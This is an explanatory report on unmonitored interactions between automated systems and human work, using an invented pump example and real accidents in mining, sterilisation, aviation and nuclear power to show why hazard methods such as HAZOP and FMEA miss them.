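# Finding Hidden Hazards Where Automated Systems Meet Human Work

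## What is an unmonitored interaction between automation and human work?

An unmonitored interaction between automation and human work occurs when an automated system affects a person's task, or the task affects the system, and nobody has assigned a sensor, alarm, procedure or person to notice the effect. The phrase is a working description rather than an established term, though several established terms are close in meaning. The subject belongs to safety engineering, which looks for ways that plants, vehicles and machines could injure people. Much of that discipline deals with broken or worn parts, such as a stuck valve, a corroded cable or a worn brake. But an unmonitored interaction can injure someone even when nothing breaks, the machine runs as designed and the worker follows the job sheet.

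None of this means that automation makes work more dangerous overall. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, report that haul-truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90% over four years that included the arrival of driverless trucks. They also describe new types of incident that came with the trucks, including collisions and near misses in which every component worked as intended.

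In an invented example, a pump fills a water tank. A controller (a small industrial computer) reads the tank level, starts the pump when the level falls below a set mark and stops it when the tank is full. A strainer, a metal basket that catches debris, sits just in front of the pump's spinning impeller and needs clearing every few weeks. The fitter's instructions on the job sheet are to clear it while the pump is stopped. The fitter finds the pump at rest, opens the housing and reaches in for the basket. Somebody elsewhere on the site then draws water, the level drops past the mark, and the controller starts the pump while the fitter's hand is close to the impeller.

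### Hazards, safeguards and modes

A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm if conditions are bad enough. This definition follows the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis. For the pump, the hazard is that the motor can start while someone has a hand in the housing. That state may occur many times without injury, because harm also requires the tank to run low while the hand is there. Leveson and Thomas separate the hazard from the eventual loss because engineers can change the system but often have little control over its surroundings. With the pump, engineers can change how it starts but can't do much about when people want water.

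The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines "hazard" more broadly. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general machine-safety standard ISO 12100, a hazard is any potential source of harm, so the impeller itself would count. The narrower definition suits this subject better because everybody already knows about the impeller, which is harmless behind a closed lid. The analyst needs to find the combination of an open lid and a live automatic start. Leveson and Thomas also warn against writing a cause into the hazard, as in "brake failure" or "operator is distracted". An analyst who writes down "level sensor fails" would miss the pump accident, because the sensor never fails in it.

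Hazard identification is the organised search for hazards before they cause harm. It comes at the start of risk assessment because people can't estimate or reduce a risk they haven't identified. ISO's draft requires designers to examine the machine's possible states and, under a separate heading, the operator's unintended behaviour and foreseeable misuse. The pump accident involves no malfunction and no misuse, so a designer would find it only by considering normal operation together with the cleaning task, which the draft also requires designers to list.

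A safeguard is anything meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm, such as an alarm, a barrier or a check. ISO uses the word only for guards and protective devices, and calls the wider group "risk reduction measures". An interlock is a safeguard that blocks an action until set conditions are met. A switch on the strainer lid that keeps the motor off while the lid is open would be an interlock, but the pump in the example has no such switch.

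A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system will respond. For example, a pump in automatic mode starts when the liquid level is low, while in manual mode it starts only when someone presses a button. The pump looks the same at rest in both modes. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard on preventing unexpected start-up, attributes much of the problem to this ambiguity. "Stopped" used to mean that the moving parts were at rest, but automation has made that link less clear. According to the standard, a significant number of hazardous events have involved machines that started unexpectedly after someone stopped them for diagnosis or repair.

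That kind of work is non-routine operation, which includes start-up, shutdown, maintenance, recovery from a fault and anything else outside normal running. It is also when people still work close to automated equipment. *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining* points out that people still clean, service and maintain the machines in Australian mines, even with driverless vehicles and remotely controlled plants. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Software and Computers* (2011) mentions a study of accidents with malfunctioning control systems in which about a third of the accident sequences included a person intervening in the disturbed system. This figure shows that such interventions are a place to look for hazards, but it cannot show how often people get hurt when nothing is wrong, because all the accidents began with a malfunction.

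Finally, clearing the strainer is a human-dependent operation, meaning a task that is safe or succeeds only if a person perceives, decides or acts correctly. The fitter has to judge whether the pump will stay off, but can only observe that it is silent and its shaft is still. Both would be equally true of a pump waiting for the tank to run low.

### Three conditions

An interaction counts as unmonitored when three things are true of it:

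1. The automated system and the person affect the same thing.
2. Harm can follow with every part, human and technical, working as specified.
3. Nobody has assigned a device, a procedure or a person to notice the conflict.

The "same thing" in the example is the pump. The controller commands its motor while the fitter has a hand inside the pump. In other cases, it could be a stretch of road, a number on a screen or a worker's attention.

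Automation can cause harm without a failure. ISO's start-up standard notes that a start during the normal sequence of an automatic cycle "is not unintended", although the operator may well regard it as unexpected. The pump's designer meant it to start, but the fitter had no reason to think it would.

The requirement that nobody is watching needs the most care. In the example, the lid has no switch. The low-level alarm does not sound, because the level has only dropped to the mark where the pump should start. The control-room screen shows the pump running, as expected when the tank is low. Someone in the control room may have a general duty to watch the plant, but that counts as monitoring only if it covers this particular conflict and comes with the information needed to see it.

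Suppose the site has a lockout rule that requires a worker to disconnect the power, lock the switch in the off position and keep the key until the job is done. If the rule covers strainers and the fitter skips it, a safeguard has failed and the accident falls outside the definition. The accident falls inside the definition if the rule exempts strainer clearing as a two-minute job and nothing else replaces the lock. Where manual isolation does not suit frequent short interventions, ISO requires the designer to provide automatic functions that prevent a start, but the imaginary pump has none.

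Real records seldom show clearly whether workers ignored a rule or the rule didn't cover the job. Leveson and Thomas cite a United Auto Workers study that attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures. "Inadequate" could describe either case, and the total does not separate them.

Anyone can test for an unmonitored interaction before an accident by taking one task and one automatic action and asking who or what would register both at the same time. This question can be answered for the strainer and the restart on any ordinary day, so the test doesn't rely on hindsight, which can always turn up something that nobody was watching.

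The nearest established term is "unsafe interaction", which Leveson and Thomas use for accidents among components that may all have worked. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* calls these "component interaction accidents" and notes that software can meet its requirements exactly and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Both terms are too broad here because they include accidents with no human task under way, such as the loss of a Mars lander whose software shut off the engines too soon. "Human-automation interaction risk", or "human-system interaction risk" in the mining literature, does involve a person, but it also includes risks that someone is already monitoring.

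The term "simultaneous operations" comes from industries such as oil and gas, where it refers to jobs that share a site and could endanger one another, such as welding beside a fuel transfer. Usually a coordinator manages these jobs. In the aircraft-maintenance procedure that Leveson and Thomas analyse, a group coordinator is responsible for making sure that jobs do not conflict. But a coordinator who lists only the jobs that people do would miss the pump's automatic restart.

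### One accident, three explanations

Suppose the fitter loses two fingers and the company investigates. If the investigators treat the accident as a component failure, they will test the level sensor, the controller and the motor starter, and all three will pass. If the company still insists on a technical remedy, it might buy a second level sensor. The pump would then start even more dependably when the tank ran low, but the new sensor would not protect a fitter.

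If the accident is treated as an operator error, the fitter is blamed for not knowing that the pump could start. The remedies are then a reprimand, a training course and perhaps a sign. A sign is useful because it tells later fitters what this one didn't know. But it works only if every one of them reads it and acts on it, and ISO's draft instructs designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of training and organisational measures compared with proven technical ones.

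Treating the accident as an interaction raises two other questions: why did a pump in automatic mode look safe to open, and why did the controller have no input from the lid? The company could fit the lid switch. It could also install a lockable isolator beside the pump so that the fitter can follow ISO's steps: disconnect the power, lock it off, release or restrain any stored energy, and verify that these measures have worked. A status light could show that the pump is waiting for a low level, and a horn with a delayed start would give the fitter time to pull back. Better still, the company could move the strainer to a length of pipe well away from the impeller, with a valve on either side. The fitter would then no longer work in the same space as the motor, and safety would depend much less on people noticing the danger.

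These remedies can create new interactions. With the lid switch fitted, a lid left open keeps the pump off while the tank drains, so someone now needs to be warned when this happens. ISO's draft requires designers to check each new measure for hazards it introduces.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar real case, which they heard from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the aircraft. One could buy stronger pedals, or blame and retrain the pilots. But the cause was the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the slight nose-down movement of an aircraft coming to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas judge the best solution to be a change to the software. They offer the case as an illustration and give no breakage figures from before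 and after such a change, but it shows how blaming the pedals or the pilots can lead a company to spend money on the wrong fix.

### Four kinds of interaction

These interactions can be sorted by what passes between the automation and the person: movement or energy, information, authority over the controls, or work. One accident can involve several of these. The pump's movement injures the fitter, but the accident also happens because the fitter lacks a piece of information.

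Interactions of movement or energy put a person's body where a machine can move or release energy. Besides motors, ISO's start-up standard covers hydraulic and pneumatic supplies, compressed springs, gravity and wind, and it counts switching on a laser as a start. The pump is a simple example. Driverless haul trucks that rolled forward as workers were boarding them involve heavier machinery.

When the interaction involves information, the automation leaves a person with a missing, late or misleading picture, or a person's work alters what the automation senses. For example, a technician might freeze the level reading to clean the sensor, as the maintenance manual allows. The controller keeps using the last value, and the tank drains while the control room sees a normal number. The pilots in the Graz simulator similarly lacked a cue. In one of the mining collisions that Burgess-Limerick and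 colleagues describe, a driver restarted a driverless truck by hand and had no sign that it was not yet broadcasting its position.

Conflicts over authority arise when a person and an automated system both act on the controls, or when the person is mistaken about which of them is in command. Suppose the stop button on the pump's local panel ends the current run but leaves automatic mode on. The fitter presses it and wrongly believes the pump is now under local control. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais reviewed scenarios of conflict between crews and autopilots and found a common element: the autopilot interfered with the pilot's goal through "hidden" changes of mode. The design of a control can cause the same confusion. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a remotely operated drill rig with an Xbox controller whose sticks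 and buttons do different things in drilling, setup and travel modes. They suggest a sound for each mode, so that the operator can tell which is active without looking at the screen. Chirgwin observes that autonomous haulage and remote operations centres change where human authority lies. This adds to the difficulty, because the person able to stop a machine may now be far from the person standing beside it.

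The remaining kind is work that automation passes back to people. It is the easiest to overlook because no machine moves and no reading is wrong. Before the controller was installed, an attendant started the pump by hand and also cleared the strainer, and could hardly do both at once. Now the controller starts the pump, and a fitter who visits every few weeks clears the strainer. Nobody is responsible for making sure the pump doesn't start during the clearing, which the attendant had done without thinking about it. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues point out more generally, in *Mining automation human-systems integration*, that automation changes people's roles and adds new tasks, and that companies often underestimate those tasks, above all the need to respond when something unanticipated happens. Older equipment can add to this work. ARIA (2011), a French government service that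 collects records of industrial accidents, warns of the risk in keeping manual devices beside automated systems for use during maintenance, shutdown and start-up.

The returned work may also fall to someone far from the machine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote an interview with a mine controller who said that 40 truck drivers used to think for themselves, whereas now a single controller looks after 25 driverless trucks on average. That is one person's account, but their white paper also cites observations from several control rooms where controllers had expected automation to reduce their workload and found that it increased it. Some went six hours without a break because nobody was free to take over their screens.

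## How do these hazards arise when every part works as designed?

The pump accident in the previous section is invented, but investigators have described real accidents that unfolded similarly. In Western Australia, a driverless mining truck followed a route that existed only in software. In California, workers skipped a step that a machine further down the line depended on. Near Amsterdam, an airliner crashed after its pilots did not realise that a faulty instrument was feeding the system that controlled the engines. In Arkansas, a nuclear reactor shut down automatically because an operator hadn't switched part of it from automatic to manual control.

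Of these cases, only the mining collision clearly fits the definition of an unmonitored interaction. The Californian workers overrode an interlock, the airliner had a component fault, and the Arkansas operator missed a step in a written procedure. But in each case most of the equipment worked as designed, and somebody acted on a mistaken belief about it.

### A route that exists only in software

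WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a report from the state's workplace safety regulator, describes the mining accident. Autonomous trucks were hauling waste on a night shift at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get under an excavator's bucket. A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late where the truck was going, tried to avoid it but collided with it. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

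The intersection and the loop were both in the control system, and someone had released the loop for use. But nobody had put up a sign, marked the turn on the ground, or told other road users about it. The driver of the water cart presumably saw a truck approaching on an ordinary stretch of road and had no reason to expect it to turn.

The truck detected the water cart, but by then it was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11 metres per second, and couldn't respond in time to avoid the collision. This kind of detection helps only if the obstacle enters the truck's path early enough, and a driver who doesn't know where the path goes may enter it at the last moment.

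The mine had fitted the water cart with an awareness system that let the driver monitor the truck's path. Even so, WorkSafe WA lists among the contributory causes that the driver was "not fully aware" of the intended path when the vehicles met. A display is a weak safeguard when people have no cue to look at it. The driver could be faulted for not monitoring the truck, but was also steering a heavy vehicle in the dark and would have needed to check a screen at a spot where the road gave no hint of a junction.

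The more serious gap was in the mine's planning, where WorkSafe WA found inadequate processes for managing changes when roads were planned and assigned in the control system. The loop could become active in the software before anyone had marked it on the ground. This is less likely with human truck drivers, because somebody has to tell them about a new turn before they can use it, and other drivers will probably hear about it in the same way, whereas a driverless truck needs only the entry in the software. The mine could close the gap by releasing a new road in the control system only after someone at the site confirms that the signs are up and that the other drivers know.

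### A skipped step on which another machine relies

Ethylene oxide, a toxic gas used to sterilise medical products, can burn at any concentration from 2.6% in air up to the pure gas. *A Case Study of an Ethylene Oxide Explosion in a Sterilization Facility* (Reza and Christiansen, 2013) explains how a plant in Ontario, California, used the gas and why the plant exploded on 19 August 2004. Reza and Christiansen weren't disinterested, because their employer, the consultancy Exponent, was working for the plant operator's property insurer. But their account agrees on the main points with that of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

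In a normal cycle, the control system seals the products in a chamber, pumps out the air and lets in ethylene oxide mixed with nitrogen. After the products have been exposed for long enough, the system pumps out the chamber and floods it with nitrogen several times to remove the remaining gas. A worker opens the door only after these washes. As the door opens, a valve at the back of the chamber opens automatically and a fan draws any leftover gas away from the worker. This "backvent" leads to a catalytic oxidiser, which heats the exhaust with an open flame and destroys traces of ethylene oxide before the exhaust goes up the stack.

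The backvent protects the worker at the door, and the oxidiser protects the air outside. But both are safe only after the nitrogen washes. The oxidiser was meant for large flows of air with very little ethylene oxide in them, and the plant had a separate acid scrubber for the concentrated gas. Without the washes, opening the door would send concentrated gas towards the oxidiser's flame.

On the day of the explosion, workers reported a fault in the system that injected gas into one of the chambers. The maintenance crew on the next shift ran several test cycles and could not reproduce it. They injected 57 kg of gas in a calibration run. The run worked and the workers who had reported the fault had gone home, so the crew decided to return the chamber to production. They pumped it down to half the test pressure and tried to open the door without running the washes, which they believed were unnecessary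 because there were no products in the chamber.

When the control software blocked them, the workers used a high-level password to bypass the washes and open the door. According to CSB (2006), a maintenance supervisor had authorised this, and Sterigenics, which ran the plant, had not made sure the supervisor understood the hazards before granting the power to override safety systems. A gas detector outside the door sounded almost immediately, but the explosion came 10 to 20 seconds after the door opened, too soon for anyone to react. It started at the flame in the oxidiser, travelled back through the ducts and blew both doors off the chamber, throwing them up to 23 metres. Glass from the control-room windows injured four people. The damage cost more than $27 million and disrupted the plant for nine months.

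A gas sensor in the chamber could have shown the crew that the gas was still there, but the plant had none in its computer-controlled chambers. The system estimated the concentration from the pressure and the amount of gas injected. Reza and Christiansen point out that suitable sensors were available, and that by 2002 the relevant fire-safety standard called for them wherever a backvent fed an oxidiser. The company had installed them in its manually operated chambers. The designers of the oxidiser system had considered a gas meter at its inlet, but no one fitted it.

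The company probably trusted the computer to make the sensors unnecessary. About seven years earlier, a similar explosion had occurred in a manually operated chamber at another of its plants, and the interlocked computer control in Ontario was meant to prevent a repeat. A hazard review of the Ontario process then failed to list this route to an explosion, probably because the reviewers didn't know about the password, Reza and Christiansen think. The reviewers had considered the automatic sequence but not how maintenance staff could leave it.

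One could reasonably object that this interaction was monitored, since the software registered that the washes were missing and people overrode it. Reza and Christiansen give the bypass and the misunderstanding behind it as the root cause. But the company had provided the override, and once the crew had used it, nothing measured the gas or stopped the vent from opening. CSB's *Sterigenics Ethylene Oxide Explosion* (2006) addresses both problems. It recommends concentration monitoring connected to alarms or interlocks, and training that explains to everyone with an override password why an empty chamber still needs washing.

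Similar accidents had happened at other plants. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required sterilisation plants to remove 99% of the ethylene oxide from their exhaust, and many installed oxidisers. Within five years, ten explosions at such plants had killed one person and injured several. Most of the explosions began when a flammable concentration of gas reached an oxidiser, and the plants involved had no interlock to keep the backvent shut while the chamber was full. The EPA dropped its backvent requirement in 1997, but California kept it.

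### A known fault with unknown consequences

The accident near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 did involve a broken part. The plane, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul, had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and the left one was faulty. The official report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

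The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot on. That autopilot and the first officer's display both used the right altimeter, which was correct. The captain's display, on the left, showed -8 feet. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, was using the left altimeter, as it normally does. It would have switched to the right one if the left had registered an error, but the left altimeter sent -8 feet as a valid reading. The aircraft was at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*, a news report on the preliminary findings.

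As the aircraft began to follow the glidepath down to the runway, the autothrottle went into a mode called "retard flare", which reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown. The mode normally comes on below 27 feet. The false height met that condition, the position of the wing flaps met another, and the engines went to idle. The right autopilot, which had the correct height, kept the aircraft on the glidepath by raising the nose as the speed fell. Each automatic system worked as designed, but they were using different heights. Because the aircraft stayed on the glidepath, the crew had one less sign that something was wrong.

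Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, write that the pilots knew about the altimeter failure, which made no difference to flying by hand, but did not recognise what the bad data would do to the autothrottle. The Dutch Safety Board was more forgiving, concluding that the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false reading, because the manuals for use in flight had no procedure for altimeter errors and the pilots' training had not covered the system in enough detail.

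There were signs of the result, if not of the cause. The word "RETARD" appeared on the pilots' displays. But Feary and Roth note that the autothrottle shared one label between two different behaviours, one of which the crew would have expected to see at that stage. At 750 feet the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash, and the artificial horizon showed the nose far too high. The crew, who were still working through the landing checklist, did not respond until the stick shaker went off at 460 feet. (The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift.)

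The first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. The captain then took over, which apparently interrupted the movement, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time someone pushed them fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of altitude left. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit, and 120 were injured.

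Boeing had known since at least 2004 that a faulty altimeter and the autothrottle were a bad combination. That year it added a warning to the guide that crews consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing if a radio altimeter is not working. The pilots had no equivalent instruction for a fault that appeared in the air. When the Board asked why, Boeing replied that a checklist for abnormal situations has to start from a failure that an alert or warning identifies, and this failure produced none. It added that the fault was too complex for a practical checklist, and that following one would needlessly take away useful functions in flight.

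Boeing's first reason would apply to many hazards of this kind, because if a procedure needs an alert to trigger it, a fault with no alert will have no procedure. The Board accepted that the emergency handbook might be the wrong place for the warning, but held that Boeing should have told pilots in 2004 by some other means, such as a bulletin. Boeing could not explain why it had not. Feary and Roth's explanation is that Boeing did not consider the fault a safety hazard. They also write that the fault was well known at both the airline and the manufacturer, although nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Pilots and mechanics who have seen a fault come and go without harm may well come to regard it as a nuisance.

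The crew were still partly at fault. Pilots are responsible for watching their airspeed, and the Board named their failure to do so as a cause, along with the mishandled recovery. The airline's rules also required them to abandon the approach if they hadn't finished their preparations by 1,000 feet, but they continued. However, nobody was assigned to notice the link between the altimeter and the autothrottle, as the pilots were with the loss of speed. A crew who understood that link would have had a reason to switch off the autothrottle, or at least watch the speed more closely, as soon as the captain's display showed -8 feet.

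### An unfinished handover

On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One was coming back into service after refuelling. The reactor was at about 20% of full power, judging by the heat it produced, but the neutron detectors outside the core showed about 30%. Technicians were about to calibrate the detectors so that the two figures matched.

The plant's integrated control system (ICS) also used the detector signal. In automatic mode, it would move the control rods in response to a change in the signal, even if the change came from a technician adjusting the instrument. Withdrawing the rods raises the reactor's power. The calibration procedure therefore began with an instruction for a control-room operator to put the control rod station in manual.

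According to a draft US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice that Beaulieu (2010) circulated in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, the technician then told an operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual." Nobody changed the setting, so the rods stayed in automatic.

Both people could easily have come away satisfied. The technician was apparently asking for an action, but the operator answered by stating the current setting. Both referred to the ICS as a whole, although the procedure concerned one station within it. The technician had a confirmation, and the operator may not have realised there was anything left to do.

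The technicians adjusted the detectors, and the control system began to withdraw the rods. Presumably the adjusted signal looked the same as a real fall in power, which the system would correct by withdrawing rods to raise power. The withdrawal continued for about 38 seconds. NRC (2010) reported that one protection channel then tripped on high power and another on high pressure in the cooling system, and that these two trips were enough to shut down the reactor. All the rods went fully in, and the plant did not need its emergency feedwater.

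According to Beaulieu, the withdrawal happened too fast for operators to work out why the rods were moving and stop it. Checking the setting before the calibration would have been much easier. Beaulieu lists the causes as a failure to follow the procedure, miscommunication, the lack of a pre-job briefing and a lack of supervision. On that reading, the event was a human error, and a safeguard had failed because the procedure did cover this conflict. But that safeguard was only one spoken exchange. The equipment allowed technicians to calibrate the detectors with the rods in automatic, so a single misunderstanding was enough to cause the event.

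Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve this. The same draft describes a 2008 incident at the River Bend reactor in Louisiana, where one operator withdrew control rods while another had the sole job of checking each step. The first operator read out the wrong target and moved six rods to position 24 instead of position 20. The checker didn't catch the error until the seventh withdrawal because the written plan was lying on the first operator's lap, and the plant hadn't made sure the checker could easily see it.

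Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, cite Arkansas as an example of an incomplete transfer of control. They consider future reactors in which people and AI-based controllers might share control, and they regard inadequate takeover as a major hazard of automation. Besides being incomplete, a takeover may take too long, happen spontaneously or be carried out incorrectly. Their unsafe scenarios cover transfers in both directions. For example, a machine might stop checking itself for faults before a person has finished taking over, or a person might take control without understanding the current state of the plant. These scenarios come from a hazard analysis rather than from accident records, so they don't show how often handovers go wrong.

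### How often and when accidents happen

It is much harder to say how common such accidents are. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* has a large collection of relevant cases, drawn from French industrial accidents recorded in the ARIA database. The analysts found 325 accidents up to the end of 2012 that involved the "processing function" of an automated system. They used this term for everything between the sensors and the valves or motors, including controllers, programs, screens and the people in the control room.

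The average number of these accidents per year tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that this may reflect the spread of centralised control, and cites a 2002 British survey in which 81% of 107 large industrial sites already had remote automated controls. That is plausible, but the study doesn't have the number of plants or operating hours needed to tell whether each plant became more dangerous. If the number of automated plants had also tripled, each would have been no more dangerous than before. These cases made up only about 1% of accidents at fixed industrial sites in the database between 1992 and 2012. In 50 of the 325 cases, the problem was that the plant had too little automation, such as a pipeline with no leak detection, so the total is not a count of people or places that automation harmed.

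The sample is also uneven. The analysts could use only accidents recorded in enough detail, and they warn that reporting varies between industries. Authorities watch some plants more closely than others, and some industries have closer relations with the people who run the database. A near miss in which a worker noticed the conflict and stepped back would probably never reach the database.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 safety-related incidents involving driverless and manually driven haul trucks at a mine in Western Australia. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, the manual trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven, and the driverless trucks averaged 866. The driverless rate was about 11% lower, a much smaller difference than the fall of more than 90% at BHP's Jimblebar mine, though the two figures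 measure different things. The difference may be due to chance. If each type of truck accounted for about half of the incidents, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve.

The change in the kind of incident is more informative. With manual trucks, the most frequent hazard was the driver's awareness, while with driverless trucks it was the condition of the haul road, including objects the truck did or did not identify. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks rather than eliminating them. But in their rates, a truck that stopped for a rock counts the same as one that hit a water cart. Driverless trucks may also record minor events that a human driver would not report, which would make them look worse than they are.

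Feary and Roth cite a Boeing report on 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed. But this group would also include a crash in which the crew flew a sound aircraft into a hillside in fog and the automation played no part. The report therefore shows that serious accidents often happen without a breakdown, but it doesn't establish that interactions with automation cause them.

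The records are more consistent about when accidents happen. More than half of the French cases occurred outside normal running, for example during maintenance or restarts. The explosion in California also fits this pattern, as it happened during troubleshooting, and so does the reactor shutdown in Arkansas, which happened during a calibration after refuelling. The mining truck and the airliner, however, were doing routine work.

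The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, reported that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. In a 2010 study of refineries, half of all incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The CSB cites both figures in a safety digest on start-ups and shutdowns.

The center published the "five times" figure in 1995, citing a 1992 survey of large property losses, so it predates most of the control systems now in use. It is also unclear what the figure measures. The CSB says in the same passage that most incidents occur during start-up, although start-up takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If start-up took up 5% of the time and had five times the normal hourly rate of incidents, it would account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95), or about 21% of incidents. To account for more than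 half, its hourly rate would have to be over 19 times the normal one. "Five times" may instead refer to the number of incidents, but then start-up alone would have a much larger share than the refinery study found for all infrequent events together. By all these figures, unusual operations are disproportionately dangerous, but it isn't clear by how much.

This pattern is to be expected, because during start-up, shutdown and maintenance people follow procedures they seldom use and work on equipment that normally runs without them. Their training may not cover these conditions either. Beaulieu describes a 2003 shutdown at the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri. The operators had received special training just beforehand, but it did not cover operation below 10% power, where they lost effective control of the reaction. Changes in the reactor's temperature and a build-up of xenon, a by-product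 that absorbs neutrons, shut the reactor down. The operators did not insert the control rods to keep it shut down until almost two hours later.

Both the French figures and the CSB's combine interactions with automation and the other dangers of non-routine work. They count a worker who opens a pipe that is still under pressure the same way as one who opens a pump that is about to restart. In one of the CSB's examples, three workers died in 2001 when hot plastic burst from a vessel they were opening after a failed start-up. The cause was a blocked vent that had let pressure build up inside.

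How investigators classify causes makes the problem worse. The French analysts attributed 275 of their cases to a failure of the processing function. They listed component failure as the direct cause of 102 of these, and "monitoring errors" by people in control rooms as the direct cause of the other 173. They had no category for an accident in which the equipment worked and nobody made a mistake.

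Some of those accidents are probably among the monitoring errors. The French Ministry of Ecology found that half of these errors were failures of perception, and that in nearly 80% of those the operator lacked the information needed to understand the situation. That comes to roughly 70 accidents, or a quarter of the 275. In some of them an instrument had broken, and in others, the ministry says, nobody had planned to monitor the relevant quantity, which is the situation this report is about. The ministry does not say how many were of each kind.

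One example combines the two. In 2005, workers at a French chemical plant were cleaning pipes that carried hydrogen chloride when one of two pressure gauges at a furnace outlet drifted, for reasons unrelated to the cleaning. The false reading caused a control valve to close, and gas escaped from the furnaces for ten minutes. Operators in the control room noticed nothing, because there was no pressure alarm and nothing compared the two gauges. An employee who lived next to the site saw the cloud and alerted the guards. The plant later installed an alarm that sounds when the readings differ. The pilots near Amsterdam had no such alarm when one altimeter showed -8 feet and the other showed the correct height.

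## Why do HAZOP and FMEA miss many of these hazards?

Three common methods for finding hazards before an accident are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard identification (HAZID) workshop. HAZOP and FMEA are good at finding out what happens when a plant deviates from its design or a component fails. But the pump in the invented example is working as designed when it injures the fitter, so a competent team can complete either analysis without noticing the danger.

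### How a HAZOP works

Rausand (2005) traces HAZOP to work in 1963 at ICI, a British chemical company. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what the designer intended.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including engineers and operating staff, with an experienced chair. The team works from a drawing of the plant's pipes and instruments. It picks one pipe, and the process designer explains what the pipe is for. The team then combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to form deviations such as "more flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the team records a problem and makes someone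 responsible for it. After the last guide word, someone highlights the pipe on the drawing as finished, and the team moves on to the next.

For the pump that fills the water tank, one completed row might look like this:

| Part | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and its pipe to the tank | No flow | Debris blocks the strainer | Tank runs dry and pump overheats | Low-level alarm; fitter clears the strainer every few weeks | Clear the strainer every week |

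This row is sensible, but following it makes the accident more likely because the fitter will reach into the pump more often. The row lists the cleaning as a safeguard, and the worksheet has no column for how the cleaning might harm the person doing it.

### How an FMEA and a HAZID workshop work

An FMEA team starts by listing each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. In many versions, the team then gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed). The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. An FMEA that ranks failures is also called an FMECA, where the C stands for criticality.

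| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Sticks at "full" | Pump never starts and tank drains; the alarm uses the same sensor and stays silent | 6 | 3 | 8 | 144 |

Multiplying the three scores can understate a serious hazard. A failure that could kill someone (severity 10) but is rare (occurrence 2) and easy to detect (detection 2) scores only 40, so many teams also review every high-severity row separately. That review would still miss the fitter's strainer accident, because no component fails in it and so there is no row to score.

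A HAZID workshop is broader and quicker, and usually takes place early in a project, before detailed drawings exist. A team goes through the site or its main activities with a checklist of hazards such as fire, toxic gas, dropped loads and moving machinery, and records causes, consequences and safeguards. Someone might well mention the pump, but the team will probably write "enclosed in housing" and move on unless someone remembers that a fitter opens the housing.

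### Where the interaction drops out

A HAZOP team has to study a plant in parts, and it can miss interactions between them. The New South Wales Department of Planning confines the discussion of each guide word to the marked pipe, the vessels at its ends and any equipment in between. Suppose the team studies the tank and its level controller on Monday and agrees that a low level should start the pump. On Tuesday it studies the pump and agrees that the fitter should clear the strainer while the pump is stopped. Both decisions are reasonable, but the team may never notice that a low level could start the pump while the fitter is clearing the strainer.

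The guidelines do include a final review of the whole drawing, with additional guide words. Primatech, a process-safety company, recommends "global nodes", entries that cover the whole process, partly because a team that looks only at individual parts can miss scenarios. These reviews give the team another chance to find what it missed, but a drawing of pipes and instruments still doesn't show where people put their hands.

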